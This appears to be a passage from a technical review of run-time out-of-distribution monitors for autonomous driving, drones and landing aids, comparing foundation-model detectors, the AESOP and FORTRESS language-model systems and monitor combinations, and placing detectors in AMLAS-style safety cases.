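In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared the image encoders of four foundation models: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO is an object detector guided by text. They fitted five kinds of model, from a simple average to a normalising flow, to the embeddings of training images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities. For the tests in real bad weather, they also used clear-weather images from ACDC, which pairs each bad-weather image with a clear view of the same place.

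The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each monitor accepted at the threshold where it accepted 95% of familiar ones. It covers one version of each encoder, each paired with a normalising flow.

| Unfamiliar images | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 37% | 59% | 46% | 16% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 43% | 65% | 69% | 2% |
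| Light artificial fog | 67% | 52% | 83% | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 21% | 9% | 54% | 0% |
| Real fog | 4% | 35% | 46% | 8% |
| Real night | 23% | 27% | 31% | 2% |
| Real rain | 22% | 58% | 58% | 35% |
| Real snow | 3% | 34% | 28% | 4% |

Grounding DINO has the lowest miss rate in most rows, but it still misses about one in six images with a real obstacle and one in three taken in real rain. It misses none of the images with artificial rain, which puts drops on the camera lens. Keser and colleagues explain that the real images show only the effects of rain on the scene. A safety case that relied on the artificial rain would therefore overstate how well the monitor detects real rain.

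The model fitted to the embeddings mattered as much as the encoder. For inserted objects, Grounding DINO's miss rate was 2% with the flow, 58% with a Gaussian mixture and over 80% with the simpler methods. These figures for Grounding DINO, their best encoder, don't support Keser and colleagues' conclusion that simple techniques are sufficient. CLIP was less sensitive to the choice of model, and its miss rate for real obstacles was lower with the mixture (23%) than with the flow (37%).

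It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from large-scale pre-training. Replacing Grounding DINO's encoder with one of the same design trained only on ImageNet raised the miss rate for real obstacles from 16% to 44%. But CLIP's ResNet-50, a smaller encoder than the one in the table, did worse on dense fog than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accepting 53% of the images compared with 25%. The evidence for foundation models is stronger for new objects than for changed conditions.

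Most of the older detectors in the comparison did poorly. On real obstacles, the energy score of a network trained on Cityscapes was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.95 for Grounding DINO. The comparison may be unfair to the energy score, which was designed for networks that give each image one label, whereas the Cityscapes network performs semantic segmentation. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, accepted only 6% of the densely foggy images but 94% of those with inserted objects.

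Several monitors rejected every image from a dataset of Indian roads. A monitor should do this when a car has left its operating area, but these monitors may have been reacting partly to a change of camera. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that benchmarks can reward this kind of reaction to style. A fairer test would drive the same car, with the same camera, through both countries.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the monitor's score predicts errors. They took a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, ran it on the Indian images, and kept the images that the Grounding DINO monitor rated most familiar. Mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, rose from 43.6% on all images to 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The score is therefore related to errors, but a car that rejected three frames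 in four would improve this measure by less than six percentage points.

The encoders are fast enough for many cameras on powerful hardware. On an Nvidia A40, a data-centre processor, CLIP's fastest encoder processed about 64 full-resolution frames a second, and the Grounding DINO encoder in the table processed about 16. These rates exclude the time needed to run the flow, and a vehicle's computer also has to run the monitored model.

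### A fast check and a slow answer

An embedding monitor can flag a scene as unusual but can't tell whether the oddity is dangerous. A language model can sometimes make that judgement, though it may take many seconds. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combine the two in a system called AESOP:

1. Before deployment, AESOP stores the embeddings of text descriptions of scenes that the robot handled well.
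2. In flight, an object detector produces a description of the current scene, and a small language model embeds it. The anomaly score is high if even the most similar stored descriptions are not very similar.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, a larger language model receives the description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It selects a fallback or lets the flight continue.
4. While the larger model is running, the planner permits only movements that keep every listed fallback within reach. This usually makes the robot slow down.

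Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the selected fallback region within a fixed time and obeys its physical limits on the way. The proof assumes that the planner has an accurate model of the robot's motion, that a feasible plan exists at the start, that the robot can remain in each fallback region indefinitely, and that the larger model answers within K time steps. The proof does not cover the alarm or the choice of fallback. If the object detector misses a burning car, both language models receive a description of an ordinary scene.

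They first tested the two language stages on written scenarios for a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and an air taxi. When it had enough varied examples stored, the embedding check detected anomalies more accurately than GPT-4 did. A model with 110 million parameters performed about as well as models with 7 billion. The threshold let 95% of ordinary descriptions pass, so at the hardware's rate of 20 checks a second it would produce an average of one false alarm a second, and the drone would spend much of its flight waiting for answers.

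For the second stage, the language models had to separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones in the air-taxi scenarios. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning did best, choosing a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, it chose a fallback for 65% of the dangerous anomalies.

The full system then flew a simulated delivery drone through 500 scenarios. The drone reached the fallback region chosen by the language model in all 500, compared with 23% of them for a planner that ignored the waiting time and 15% for one that looked for a fallback only after the danger was known. A drone that safely reached a landing site the model had wrongly chosen would still count as a success.

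The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but the measured times for the hardware demonstration were much longer.

| Component | Average time |
|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.025 s |
| Small embedding model | 0.028 s |
| Planner | 0.023 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 18.9 s |

The first three ran on a small onboard computer and were fast enough for 20 checks a second. The last two ran in the cloud, and neither would meet the 1.5-second limit. The simulated drone flew at about 2.5 metres a second, so it would cover about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. It could hover instead, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop and wait in the same way. Newer language models will have changed both the accuracy and the response times, so a developer has to measure the two together, on the model and connection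 that the system will use. The limit also has to allow for the slowest answer. GPT-4's response times had a standard deviation of almost 4 seconds, and a lost connection could delay the answer indefinitely.

### Planning towards a safe place

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which finds its own regions, whereas AESOP chooses from regions that engineers have defined in advance. FORTRESS needs a separate run-time monitor to raise the alarm, and it does its slow reasoning before the alarm is raised.

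During normal operation, a vision-language model receives a camera image and a strategy such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". It marks suitable points in the image, and the robot uses depth data to convert them into positions, which it stores. The query can take several seconds, but this delay matters little because there is no emergency yet. Some of the suggested points are unsafe, for example because people are standing nearby, so the robot needs a second check.

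To identify dangerous places, FORTRESS uses a language model to list possible failure modes, such as "near human" or "high temperature". It embeds each failure mode φ and measures its distance from the descriptions of known safe scenes. It then sets a threshold Δ_φ so that at least a fraction 1 − α of the safe descriptions are at least Δ_φ away from φ. A place counts as dangerous if the description of its surroundings is closer than Δ_φ to any failure mode φ. When the alarm is triggered, a conventional planner looks for a path to a stored position, avoiding both the dangerous places and physical obstacles.

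The thresholds come from conformal prediction, so they control only false alarms, as the conformal wrappers do. With ten failure modes and α = 0.01, between about 1% and 10% of safe descriptions would count as dangerous. A hazard can still go undetected if it is unlike any listed failure mode or if the object detector doesn't describe it.

Ganai and colleagues tested the check on artificial descriptions for a boat and a road vehicle, and on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The robot had to recognise that a ladder is safe to approach but a person on a ladder is not. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of dangerous descriptions recognised and the share of safe descriptions accepted.

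| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FORTRESS has the best result in each column, but with a different embedding model each time. Voyage AI, for example, did well on the boat test but less well on the robot data. The averages also don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, a difference that matters for safety. On the robot data, o4-mini recognised every dangerous description but wrongly rejected 30% of the safe ones, while the best version of FORTRESS missed 18% of the dangerous ones and rejected only 2% of the safe ones. An engineer might prefer o4-mini if stopping is harmless and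 there is time to wait for its answer.

Ganai and colleagues also report that FORTRESS improved safety and planning success in simulation and on a real drone. These results are better evidence for the combined system than accuracy on descriptions, but the system still depends on the separate monitor to raise the alarm in time.

### What the encoder has already seen

Hodge and colleagues warn that a foundation model's pre-training data may include supposedly unfamiliar inputs, which would compromise the model's ability to detect them. But this exposure doesn't obviously harm the detector. An encoder trained on thousands of images of horses is probably better at separating a horse from a car, and the horse is still OOD for a monitored model that wasn't trained on horses.

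The bigger problem is that test results may not carry over to objects missing from the encoder's training data, such as a newly designed delivery robot, if the encoder was trained on the test images or many like them. The developers can't check which objects are missing if the supplier keeps the training data secret.

Keser and colleagues reply that leakage did not influence their results. DINOv2's training data include Cityscapes and ACDC, but the best results came from CLIP and Grounding DINO. The reply is fairly convincing for Grounding DINO, whose listed training sets include none of the driving datasets. It is less convincing for CLIP, whose training set is private. The researchers argue that specialised driving images differ greatly from captioned web pictures, but that difference makes overlap unlikely rather than impossible.

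DINOv2's poor results are also inconclusive, because its training data included both familiar and unfamiliar test images, and nobody knows how it would have performed without them. A developer can avoid testing on exact copies of training images by using private recordings made after the encoder's training ended. These recordings will still show many kinds of object that appeared in the encoder's training data, so some of the test objects should be new designs.

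### Fine-tuning, noise and updates

Fine-tuning can make an encoder more useful for one kind of shift and less useful for another. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which it reduced robustness on OOD data because the model lost some of its general knowledge. Fort and colleagues found that fine-tuning the encoder on CIFAR-100 raised a detector's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99 when the detector was given one example of each unfamiliar CIFAR-10 class. Their test included new classes but no fog or darkness, so it doesn't contradict the finding that Hodge and colleagues cite. Leaving the encoder unchanged, as Keser and colleagues do, avoids the risk of losing robustness but may make the detector less sensitive to new classes. A developer who fine-tunes the encoder has to repeat the tests for both new classes and changes in conditions such as fog or darkness.

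Hodge and colleagues also describe a trade-off between sensitivity to subtle differences in meaning and robustness to noise. They warn that the accuracy of foundation models can collapse after slight noise or a minor change of domain. In a monitor, a small disturbance could move a familiar image out of the familiar region, or an unfamiliar one into it. Adding ordinary sensor noise to the calibration images would make the monitor reject fewer familiar images, but it would also widen the region that the monitor accepts. The light fog results show that the right sensitivity is hard to choose. Even Grounding DINO accepted 36% of those images, which is a serious weakness if the pedestrian network fails in light fog but desirable if the network still works.

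A supplier's update to the encoder can invalidate the monitor without any change to the car. Stored embeddings, clusters and thresholds are specific to one version of the encoder, and a new version may give the same image a different embedding. In the FORTRESS results on the robot data, replacing one embedding model with another lowered balanced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.66, even with new thresholds. An update will usually change less than switching suppliers would, but the developer can't know how much without repeating the tests.

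The usual remedy is to keep a fixed copy of the model on the vehicle. This is practical for a small encoder but difficult for a large language model in the cloud, where an update could also increase the response time beyond the limit K in AESOP's proof. The developer would need a contract that keeps the old version available until the new one has passed its tests.

### Explanations after the alarm

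Hodge and colleagues expect language models to make alarms easier to understand by explaining them in words, but the explanation may not describe the computation that caused the alarm. In AESOP, the alarm comes from a similarity between embeddings. The larger language model starts only afterwards and works from a description of the scene, so its account of the danger is a separate assessment. If an unusual but harmless word in the description triggered the alarm and the model then identified a nearby crane as the danger, an investigator who read only the model's text would wrongly conclude that the crane had caused the alarm.

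The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer is closer to the decision, and it affects the result. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on the air-taxi anomalies from 0.79 to 0.90. This average gain doesn't show that the stated reason determined a particular answer. If the model cites a crane, for example, an engineer can test this by removing the crane from the description and checking whether the answer changes.

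Embedding checks allow a plainer record. AESOP, like other nearest-neighbour detectors, could log the closest stored examples, and FORTRESS could log which failure mode's threshold a place had crossed. These records would be accurate because they would contain the numbers the system used, but they would not show why the encoder placed two descriptions close together.

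## How the families compare on assurance needs

None of the five detector families meets all six needs of a safety case. In the table, M marks entries based on measurement and A marks those based on argument. Proofs count as argument because they hold only under their assumptions.

| Need | Filters | Wrappers trained on ID data | Rule-based and verified monitors | Density and generative models | Foundation-model detectors |
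|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates tied to a hazard | Weak: they accept many confident errors (M) | Mixed: good on heavy rain, worse on new objects (M) | Good for limits that a sensor can measure (A) | Weak: they can rate simple unfamiliar images as normal (M) | Mixed: good on new objects, weaker on light fog and real rain (M) |
| Independence from the model's failures | Low: they read the network that fails (M) | Medium: separate algorithm, same training data (A) | High with other sensors (A), low with shared networks (M) | Medium on raw inputs, low on the model's features (A) | Medium: separate encoder, often the same camera (A) |
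| Bounded response time | Good: little extra computation, except for ODIN (A) | Good for single frames (M), slow for long windows (A) | Good: simple comparisons (M) | Poor for diffusion models (M) | Good for embeddings, poor for large language models (M) |
| Guarantee with stated assumptions | None on unfamiliar inputs (A) | Limit on false alarms if inputs are exchangeable (A) | Exact for the rule, not for the danger (A) | Usually none; one bound covers only the sampled distribution (A) | At most a limit on false alarms (A) |
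| Interpretable alarm | Poor: the score gives no cause (A) | Good for image properties, poor for distances (A) | Good: the log can name the broken rule (A) | Poor: a low probability gives no cause (A) | Medium: the log can show the nearest known scenes (A) |
| Validity after updates | Poor: retraining changes the scores (M) | Good if they read only the input (A) | Good with other sensors, poor for boxes (A) | Good on raw inputs, poor on the model's features (A) | Good if the model changes (A), poor if the encoder does (M) |

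The rows on guarantees and interpretation are supported only by argument. Measuring how well people understand an alarm would require testing, for instance, whether drivers who see "too dark" respond better than drivers who see "unfamiliar input". The measurements in the first row are less useful than they look because most count unfamiliar images rather than accidents avoided.

Some entries depend on how one classifies the methods. Box monitors are grouped with the rules because they apply explicit limits, but they read from the monitored network and are filters by Hodge and colleagues' definition. According to the same review, wrappers are often specific to one model, so a wrapper may stop working when the model is retrained, even though it is a separate program.

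### Run time on a shared processor

Published run times were measured on different computers, so they are useful for judging which methods are feasible but not for ranking the families. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) timed three CLIP-based detectors on a single GPU at 3.2 to 4.2 milliseconds per image, with about 0.4 GB of memory. *SAM3-O2D2*, which checks each detected object with a separate image model, took 0.1 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor. The fastest version of an earlier method took 0.48 seconds.

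On a vehicle, the detector must also share limited computing power with the monitored model. In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) therefore shrink a variational autoencoder's encoder to fit a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer, by training a smaller network to reproduce the larger encoder's codes. Constraints during training keep properties such as brightness in separate parts of the code, so that users can still tell which property triggered an alarm. Without these constraints, compression could make the detector less interpretable as well as less accurate.

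A detector that has a deadline must meet it even on its slowest run. *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) compares detectors for time series and finds that two generative ones had fairly competitive minimum times but much higher maximum times. The test covered only ten runs, which is far too few to establish a worst case.

Detectors that do the same job can need very different amounts of memory. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) notes that a nearest-neighbour detector for ImageNet stores the features of the whole training set, while the paper's own method stores 0.04 MB.

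A detector can also compute its score quickly but raise the alarm late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) measured the delay of eight detectors for reinforcement learning, including PEDM, which had raised the most timely alarms in the robot-arm test by Haider and colleagues. In the benchmark, PEDM's threshold was its highest score on held-out familiar data. Many strange states scored above normal ones but stayed below that threshold until late in the episode. The detectors with the shortest delays were often worse at separating strange states from normal ones.

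### Three monitors on a landing aid

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. They tuned YOLOv5-n, a small object detector suited to real-time use, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway. A match required an intersection over union of at least 0.7, which is a strict threshold.

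The first monitor applied the landing-cone rules, the second checked four image properties, and the third drew boxes around the logits of correct training detections. The system rejected an image if any monitor in use raised an alarm. The last two columns of the table are ratios calculated from the other columns.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
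|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| Cone and properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% | 19.5% |
| Cone and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
| Properties and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% | 18.0% |
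| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

Without monitors, 20.2% of the images caused errors. All three monitors together cut this to 10.5%, but they also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of all images, which is 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. (The error rate itself is slightly puzzling. The reported recall of 0.781 means that the network missed the runway in 21.9% of images, which is more than the total error rate. The gap is too small to change the comparison.)

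Much of the reduction comes from rejecting many images. The three monitors rejected 40.8% of the test set and caught about 215 of the 447 errors. Rejecting as many images at random would have caught about 182. Among the images that the system accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The cone and boxes achieved the same fall without the image properties.

The image-property monitor did hardly better than chance. It caught about 91 errors, while randomly rejecting the same number of images would have caught 85. The box monitor caught about 88, compared with 47 for random rejection. This is a clear advantage, although images of the same runway are so similar that the test set provides less evidence than its size suggests.

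The cone monitor's low figure is less of a fault because the monitor rejected images from outside the operational design domain (ODD), where a rejection is justified even if the network was right. Inside the cone, the other two monitors rejected a further 26% of the images, and the network was wrong on only a quarter of those.

The property monitor rejected about 18% of the images inside the cone. With the 1% threshold that Dario and colleagues give as an example, a monitor that checks four properties should reject only a few per cent of familiar images. The most likely explanation is that the 22 training runways don't cover the range of brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content found in the 79 new ones. Collecting images of more runways might therefore help more than improving the formula.

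In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues left out the cone monitor and corrupted the test images in five ways at three strengths. Each cell gives the network's error rate, then the share of images that the property monitor rejected.

| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28%, 81% | 45%, 98% | 61%, 100% |
| Defocus blur | 25%, 34% | 42%, 100% | 62%, 100% |
| Fog | 24%, 40% | 26%, 79% | 29%, 95% |
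| Frosted blur | 27%, 20% | 39%, 19% | 41%, 72% |
| Gaussian noise | 32%, 100% | 60%, 100% | 82%, 100% |

The property monitor had a residual hazard of zero in six of the fifteen cases, but in all six it rejected practically every image, so it didn't separate errors from correct answers. It did detect the corruption, since it rejected only 19% of clean images. For a landing aid approved only for clear weather, rejecting every noisy or blurred image may be the right response.

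Medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor rejected no more images than it did without corruption.

The box monitor caught 6% to 34% of the errors on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of all images but on only 36% of those the monitor rejected, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught more errors. This is probably because the noise stopped the network from drawing any box, which left the monitor no logits to check.

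Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is insufficient for safety-critical systems. They report no run times.

### Driving scenes and tissue images

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* includes a random monitor in its comparison, which more papers should do. Four monitors used the same eight properties, such as weather, time of day and contrast, to predict whether a car's object detector would miss something. Two of them, a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree, were about as good as the random monitor.

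The paper's own monitor, which uses readable fuzzy rules, rarely rejected a correct answer but caught only about 4% of the errors. When the only error counted was missing a stopped car ahead, it caught none. A neural network caught about 85% of these misses but rejected 77% of all images.

These results are rough because only about a dozen images contained the dangerous error. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sums for ordinary misses range from 0.40 to 0.47. The paper attributes the small gain of the fuzzy rules to an ODD that already excludes unreliable conditions. This explanation is hard to accept because the object detector still missed something in at least 40% of the images inside the ODD.

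Three detectors in the driving benchmark by Keser and colleagues take their features from the same network design, a ResNet-50, trained in different ways. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, they missed the following shares of unfamiliar ones.

| Source of the features | Score | Real obstacles missed | Dense artificial fog missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitored segmentation network | Nearest neighbours | 78% | 88% |
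| A network trained on ImageNet | Gaussian mixture | 62% | 28% |
| CLIP | Gaussian mixture | 36% | 47% |

The monitored network's own features did worst in both columns. Part of the difference may be because the first row uses a different score. As with the flows, CLIP's pre-training helped with new objects but not with fog.

Rankings can change even more between domains. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) applied nine scores to one frozen CLIP encoder, first on natural photographs and then on images of colorectal tissue. From one photograph test to one tissue test, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.436 for the energy score, from 0.879 to 0.299 for maximum softmax probability, and from 0.977 to 0.312 for a score that matches images with class names. An AUROC below 0.5 means that familiar tissue tends to be scored as more unusual than unfamiliar tissue. The Mahalanobis distance, which was behind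 the energy score on photographs, fell only from 0.931 to 0.796.

None of the nine scores did much better than chance on tissue from an unrelated source. A developer therefore can't choose a detector for one domain by its rank in another, and may find that no available detector is good enough.

### When a second detector helps

Two detectors that each miss 10% of unfamiliar inputs will both miss the same 1% only if their misses are independent. In general, the joint miss rate is p² + r·p(1 − p), where p is the miss rate of each detector and r is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint rate from 1% to 3.7%.

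Two detectors' misses can be correlated even if they share no code or data, because some inputs are hard for both. For example, if half of all foggy frames show thin fog, and each detector misses 20% of those but none of the dense-fog frames, each misses 10% of foggy frames overall. Even if their misses are independent within thin fog, both detectors miss 4% of thin-fog frames. That is 2% of all foggy frames, twice the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

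Multiplying miss rates also gives the wrong joint rate when the detectors cover different threats. During a foggy approach inside the landing cone, the cone monitor misses every frame, so the joint miss rate equals that of the image monitor alone. The cone monitor is still useful because it catches approaches at the wrong angle. An engineer should credit each monitor with the threats it covers, but not multiply their miss rates.

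On the clean runway images, the three monitors' separate safety gains sum to 0.127, and their combined gain is 0.097. Dario and colleagues regard this as nearly a match and as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But small gains overlap little however good the monitors are. Three monitors that rejected the same shares of images at random would come closer to a match, with separate gains totaling 0.101 and a combined gain of 0.086.

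The combined gain is also close to the 0.102 expected if the detectors' misses were independent. This too is weak evidence, because random monitors are also perfectly independent, and independence is valuable only if each detector is better than chance on its own.

*CORE* (2026) also shows that a low correlation between two scores doesn't necessarily mean they complement each other. In one existing method, the two scores were almost uncorrelated because one had an AUROC of 0.50 and contributed only noise. In another, both scores used the network's full features and had a correlation of 0.75, so the second mostly repeated the first. The paper's own method takes its two scores from separate parts of the feature space. Their correlation was 0.30 to 0.40, and each could catch cases that the other missed.

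A fair comparison must also count the false alarms that each extra detector adds. *TriScore* (2026) compares three scores at a false-alarm rate of 5% each and finds that each flags 2% to 9% of adversarial inputs that the other two missed. It then tests their combination at 5% in total, as a fair comparison requires.

Averaging the detectors' scores is riskier than raising an alarm when any one detector flags an input, because a bad score can offset a good one. On tissue images, the plain average of all nine scores tested by Wisell and Sekeh had an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.799 for the best single score. *Agentic Ensemble with Vision-Language Models for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) also reports a drop for CLIP-based detectors, from 0.742 for the best one to 0.725 for the average.

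Wisell and Sekeh recover most of the loss by giving each score the weight max(0, 2A − 1), where A is its AUROC on a small labelled sample, so a score no better than chance gets a weight of zero. The weighted average reached 0.787. They also used language models to choose which detectors to run on each image, but choosing at random with the same weights worked equally well (0.766 compared with 0.763). As few as 50 labelled images were enough, but they must come from the domain where the system will work and include unfamiliar examples, which developers of a safety-critical system may not have.

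The following pairs share causes of failure. Most of the entries rest on argument.

| Pair | Shared cause of failure |
|---|---|
| Two detectors that read the same network's features | The network gives an unfamiliar object the features of a familiar one |
| A filter and a wrapper that reads only the input | Both learned from the same incomplete or contaminated data |
| A density model on pixels and an autoencoder | Both tend to favour simple images, such as foggy ones |
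| Two foundation-model detectors with the same encoder | The encoder places two different scenes close together |
| A check of the planned motion and a filter on the same camera network | The network misses an object, so neither has anything to check |
| A position rule and an image-based detector | Few, such as an error in the ODD or readings from different moments |

Some evidence for the first row comes from a neighbouring field, the detection of AI-generated images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combines detectors and finds that two versions with the same architecture were the least diverse pair. Training the same design again is therefore a poor way to add a diverse second detector.

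The last pair shares the fewest causes because the position rule uses a different sensor. An aircraft already carries the instruments that the landing-cone rules need, so they add little cost. A car may need new hardware, and *TRIM* (2026) notes that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always cost-effective in production vehicles.

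## The detector's place in a safety case

An assessor has to judge what a detector's test results prove about harm to people. A safety case connects the results to a hazard through claims, evidence, argument and context. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car detects unfamiliar road users in time to stop". Evidence is a record that supports the claim, such as a test report. The argument gives the reasons the evidence is sufficient, and the context gives the conditions in which the claim applies, such as daylight and a speed limit.

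Suppose a car's detector raised an alarm in all of 300 separate fog banks during testing. This result supports a claim about how the detector performs on the car's routes only when combined with an argument that the test fog resembles the fog on those routes. If the manufacturer later fits a different camera, that argument no longer holds, even though the test report is unchanged.

### The six stages of AMLAS

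*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a machine-learning component's safety case alongside the component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the method produces. AMLAS covers only the component, so the acceptable level of risk has to come from an analysis of the whole system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) addresses the whole system.

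AMLAS deals with run-time monitoring mainly in its last stage, but a detector can contribute to all six stages. Most entries in the last column of the table below extend AMLAS to detectors.

| Stage | What the developers do | What a detector contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocate system safety requirements to the component | A share of the hazard for the detector and fallback to control |
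| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements | Limits on misses, false alarms and delay |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | A search for gaps and stray images |
| 4. Model learning | Train and select a model, and log the decisions | A threshold, with the reasons for it |
| 5. Verification | Have independent testers check every requirement | Results on unfamiliar inputs that the developers haven't seen |
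| 6. Deployment | Integrate the component and monitor it in use | Alarms and a record of them |

In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The developers turn such a system requirement into figures for the network, such as an accuracy of at least 0.93 at reporting whether a person is present. That figure doesn't cover kinds of road user missing from the data. A detector needs its own requirement, for example an alarm within half a second in at least 90% of encounters with a stated list of unfamiliar road users.

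Hawkins and colleagues require checks on the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They give the example of 43 road signs seen at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Spread evenly, 100,000 images would give only about six for each. Counting images also reveals gaps only in the properties that someone thought to list. A detector trained on the development data and run on new recordings from the planned routes can find other things the data lacks, such as signs covered in stickers, but only if they appear in the recordings.

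The testers' data must stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model until it passed on those particular samples. When testing a detector, hiding whole kinds of input is also worthwhile. If the developers set the threshold using fog, a test on more fog shows little about how well the detector recognizes smoke.

During deployment, the developers must monitor the assumptions behind the safety case. If they assume that a car will drive in daylight, for instance, the car can measure the light level and hand control to a person when it gets too dark. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest comparing inputs statistically with the training data. The safety case then needs a claim that monitoring will identify any erroneous behaviour that could violate a safety requirement, and another that the system's response will be acceptable.

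The monitoring claim leaves a gap for unfamiliar inputs. It refers to erroneous behaviour that the developers have identified, which they predict largely from their own tests, so it doesn't cover errors on kinds of input that nobody foresaw.

The suggested methods for tolerating errors have a similar limit. In one example, a pedestrian network is required to be 80% accurate but can't achieve this on every frame, so the system takes a majority vote over several. If the network were right in 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a vote over five frames would be right 94% of the time. But a network trained without images of wheelchairs may misclassify the same wheelchair user in all five frames, in which case the vote will also be wrong.

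### From a hazard to a safe state

Consider a self-driving car whose operational design domain (ODD) is dry roads in daylight at up to 72 km/h. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for someone at a pedestrian crossing. One possible cause is that its pedestrian network misreads an unfamiliar input. An argument about that cause could run as follows:

1. Within the ODD, misread unfamiliar inputs cause no more than their allocated share of collisions at crossings.
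2. Nobody can show that the network reads such inputs reliably, so this claim depends on a detector and a fallback.
3. The detector raises an alarm on a stated list of threats, including wheelchairs, people carrying large objects, and dirt on the lens.
4. The alarm comes early enough for the car to stop before the crossing.
5. Stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is a safe state on these roads.
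6. The car therefore stops in enough of these encounters to meet its target.

An assessor should look for the doubt that could defeat each supporting claim. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches at least 90% of encounters with the stated threats | Tests on separate encounters | The test encounters are easier than those on the road |
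| It causes at most one needless stop per 10,000 km | Recorded drives on the planned routes | The drives took place in one season |
| The brake command follows within 0.5 seconds of the object coming into view | Worst-case timing on the car's own computer | Another program delays the detector |
| Stopping in the lane is safe | Analysis of the routes and track tests | A lorry is following too closely, or the car stops on a railway crossing |
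| The detector catches threats just as often when the network misreads them | Results for both on the same encounters | Both fail when contrast is low |

The sub-claims must all hold in the same encounter for the system to handle it safely. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters in which the network misreads an unfamiliar road user. The detector catches 90% of them, 95% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback works in 98% of the timely cases. The system then handles about 838 encounters safely, compared with 900 if every detection led to a safe outcome.

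This multiplication doesn't assume independence, because each percentage applies only to the cases left by the step before. The 90% must therefore be measured on encounters in which the network was wrong. A rate measured on all unfamiliar road users could be higher, because it would include those that both the network and the detector handle well.

### A time budget

The requirement in the AMLAS example applies from 50 metres before the crossing. At 72 km/h, the car covers 20 metres a second. The following budget assumes a camera running at ten frames a second, an alarm after three flagged frames in a row, and braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road. The times in the budget are also assumed.

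| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next frame, at worst | 0.10 s | 2.0 m |
| Transfer the image and compute the score | 0.10 s | 2.0 m |
| Confirm the alarm with two more frames | 0.20 s | 4.0 m |
| Choose the fallback and send the command | 0.10 s | 2.0 m |
| Build up brake pressure | 0.30 s | 6.0 m |
| Brake to a standstill | 3.33 s | 33.3 m |
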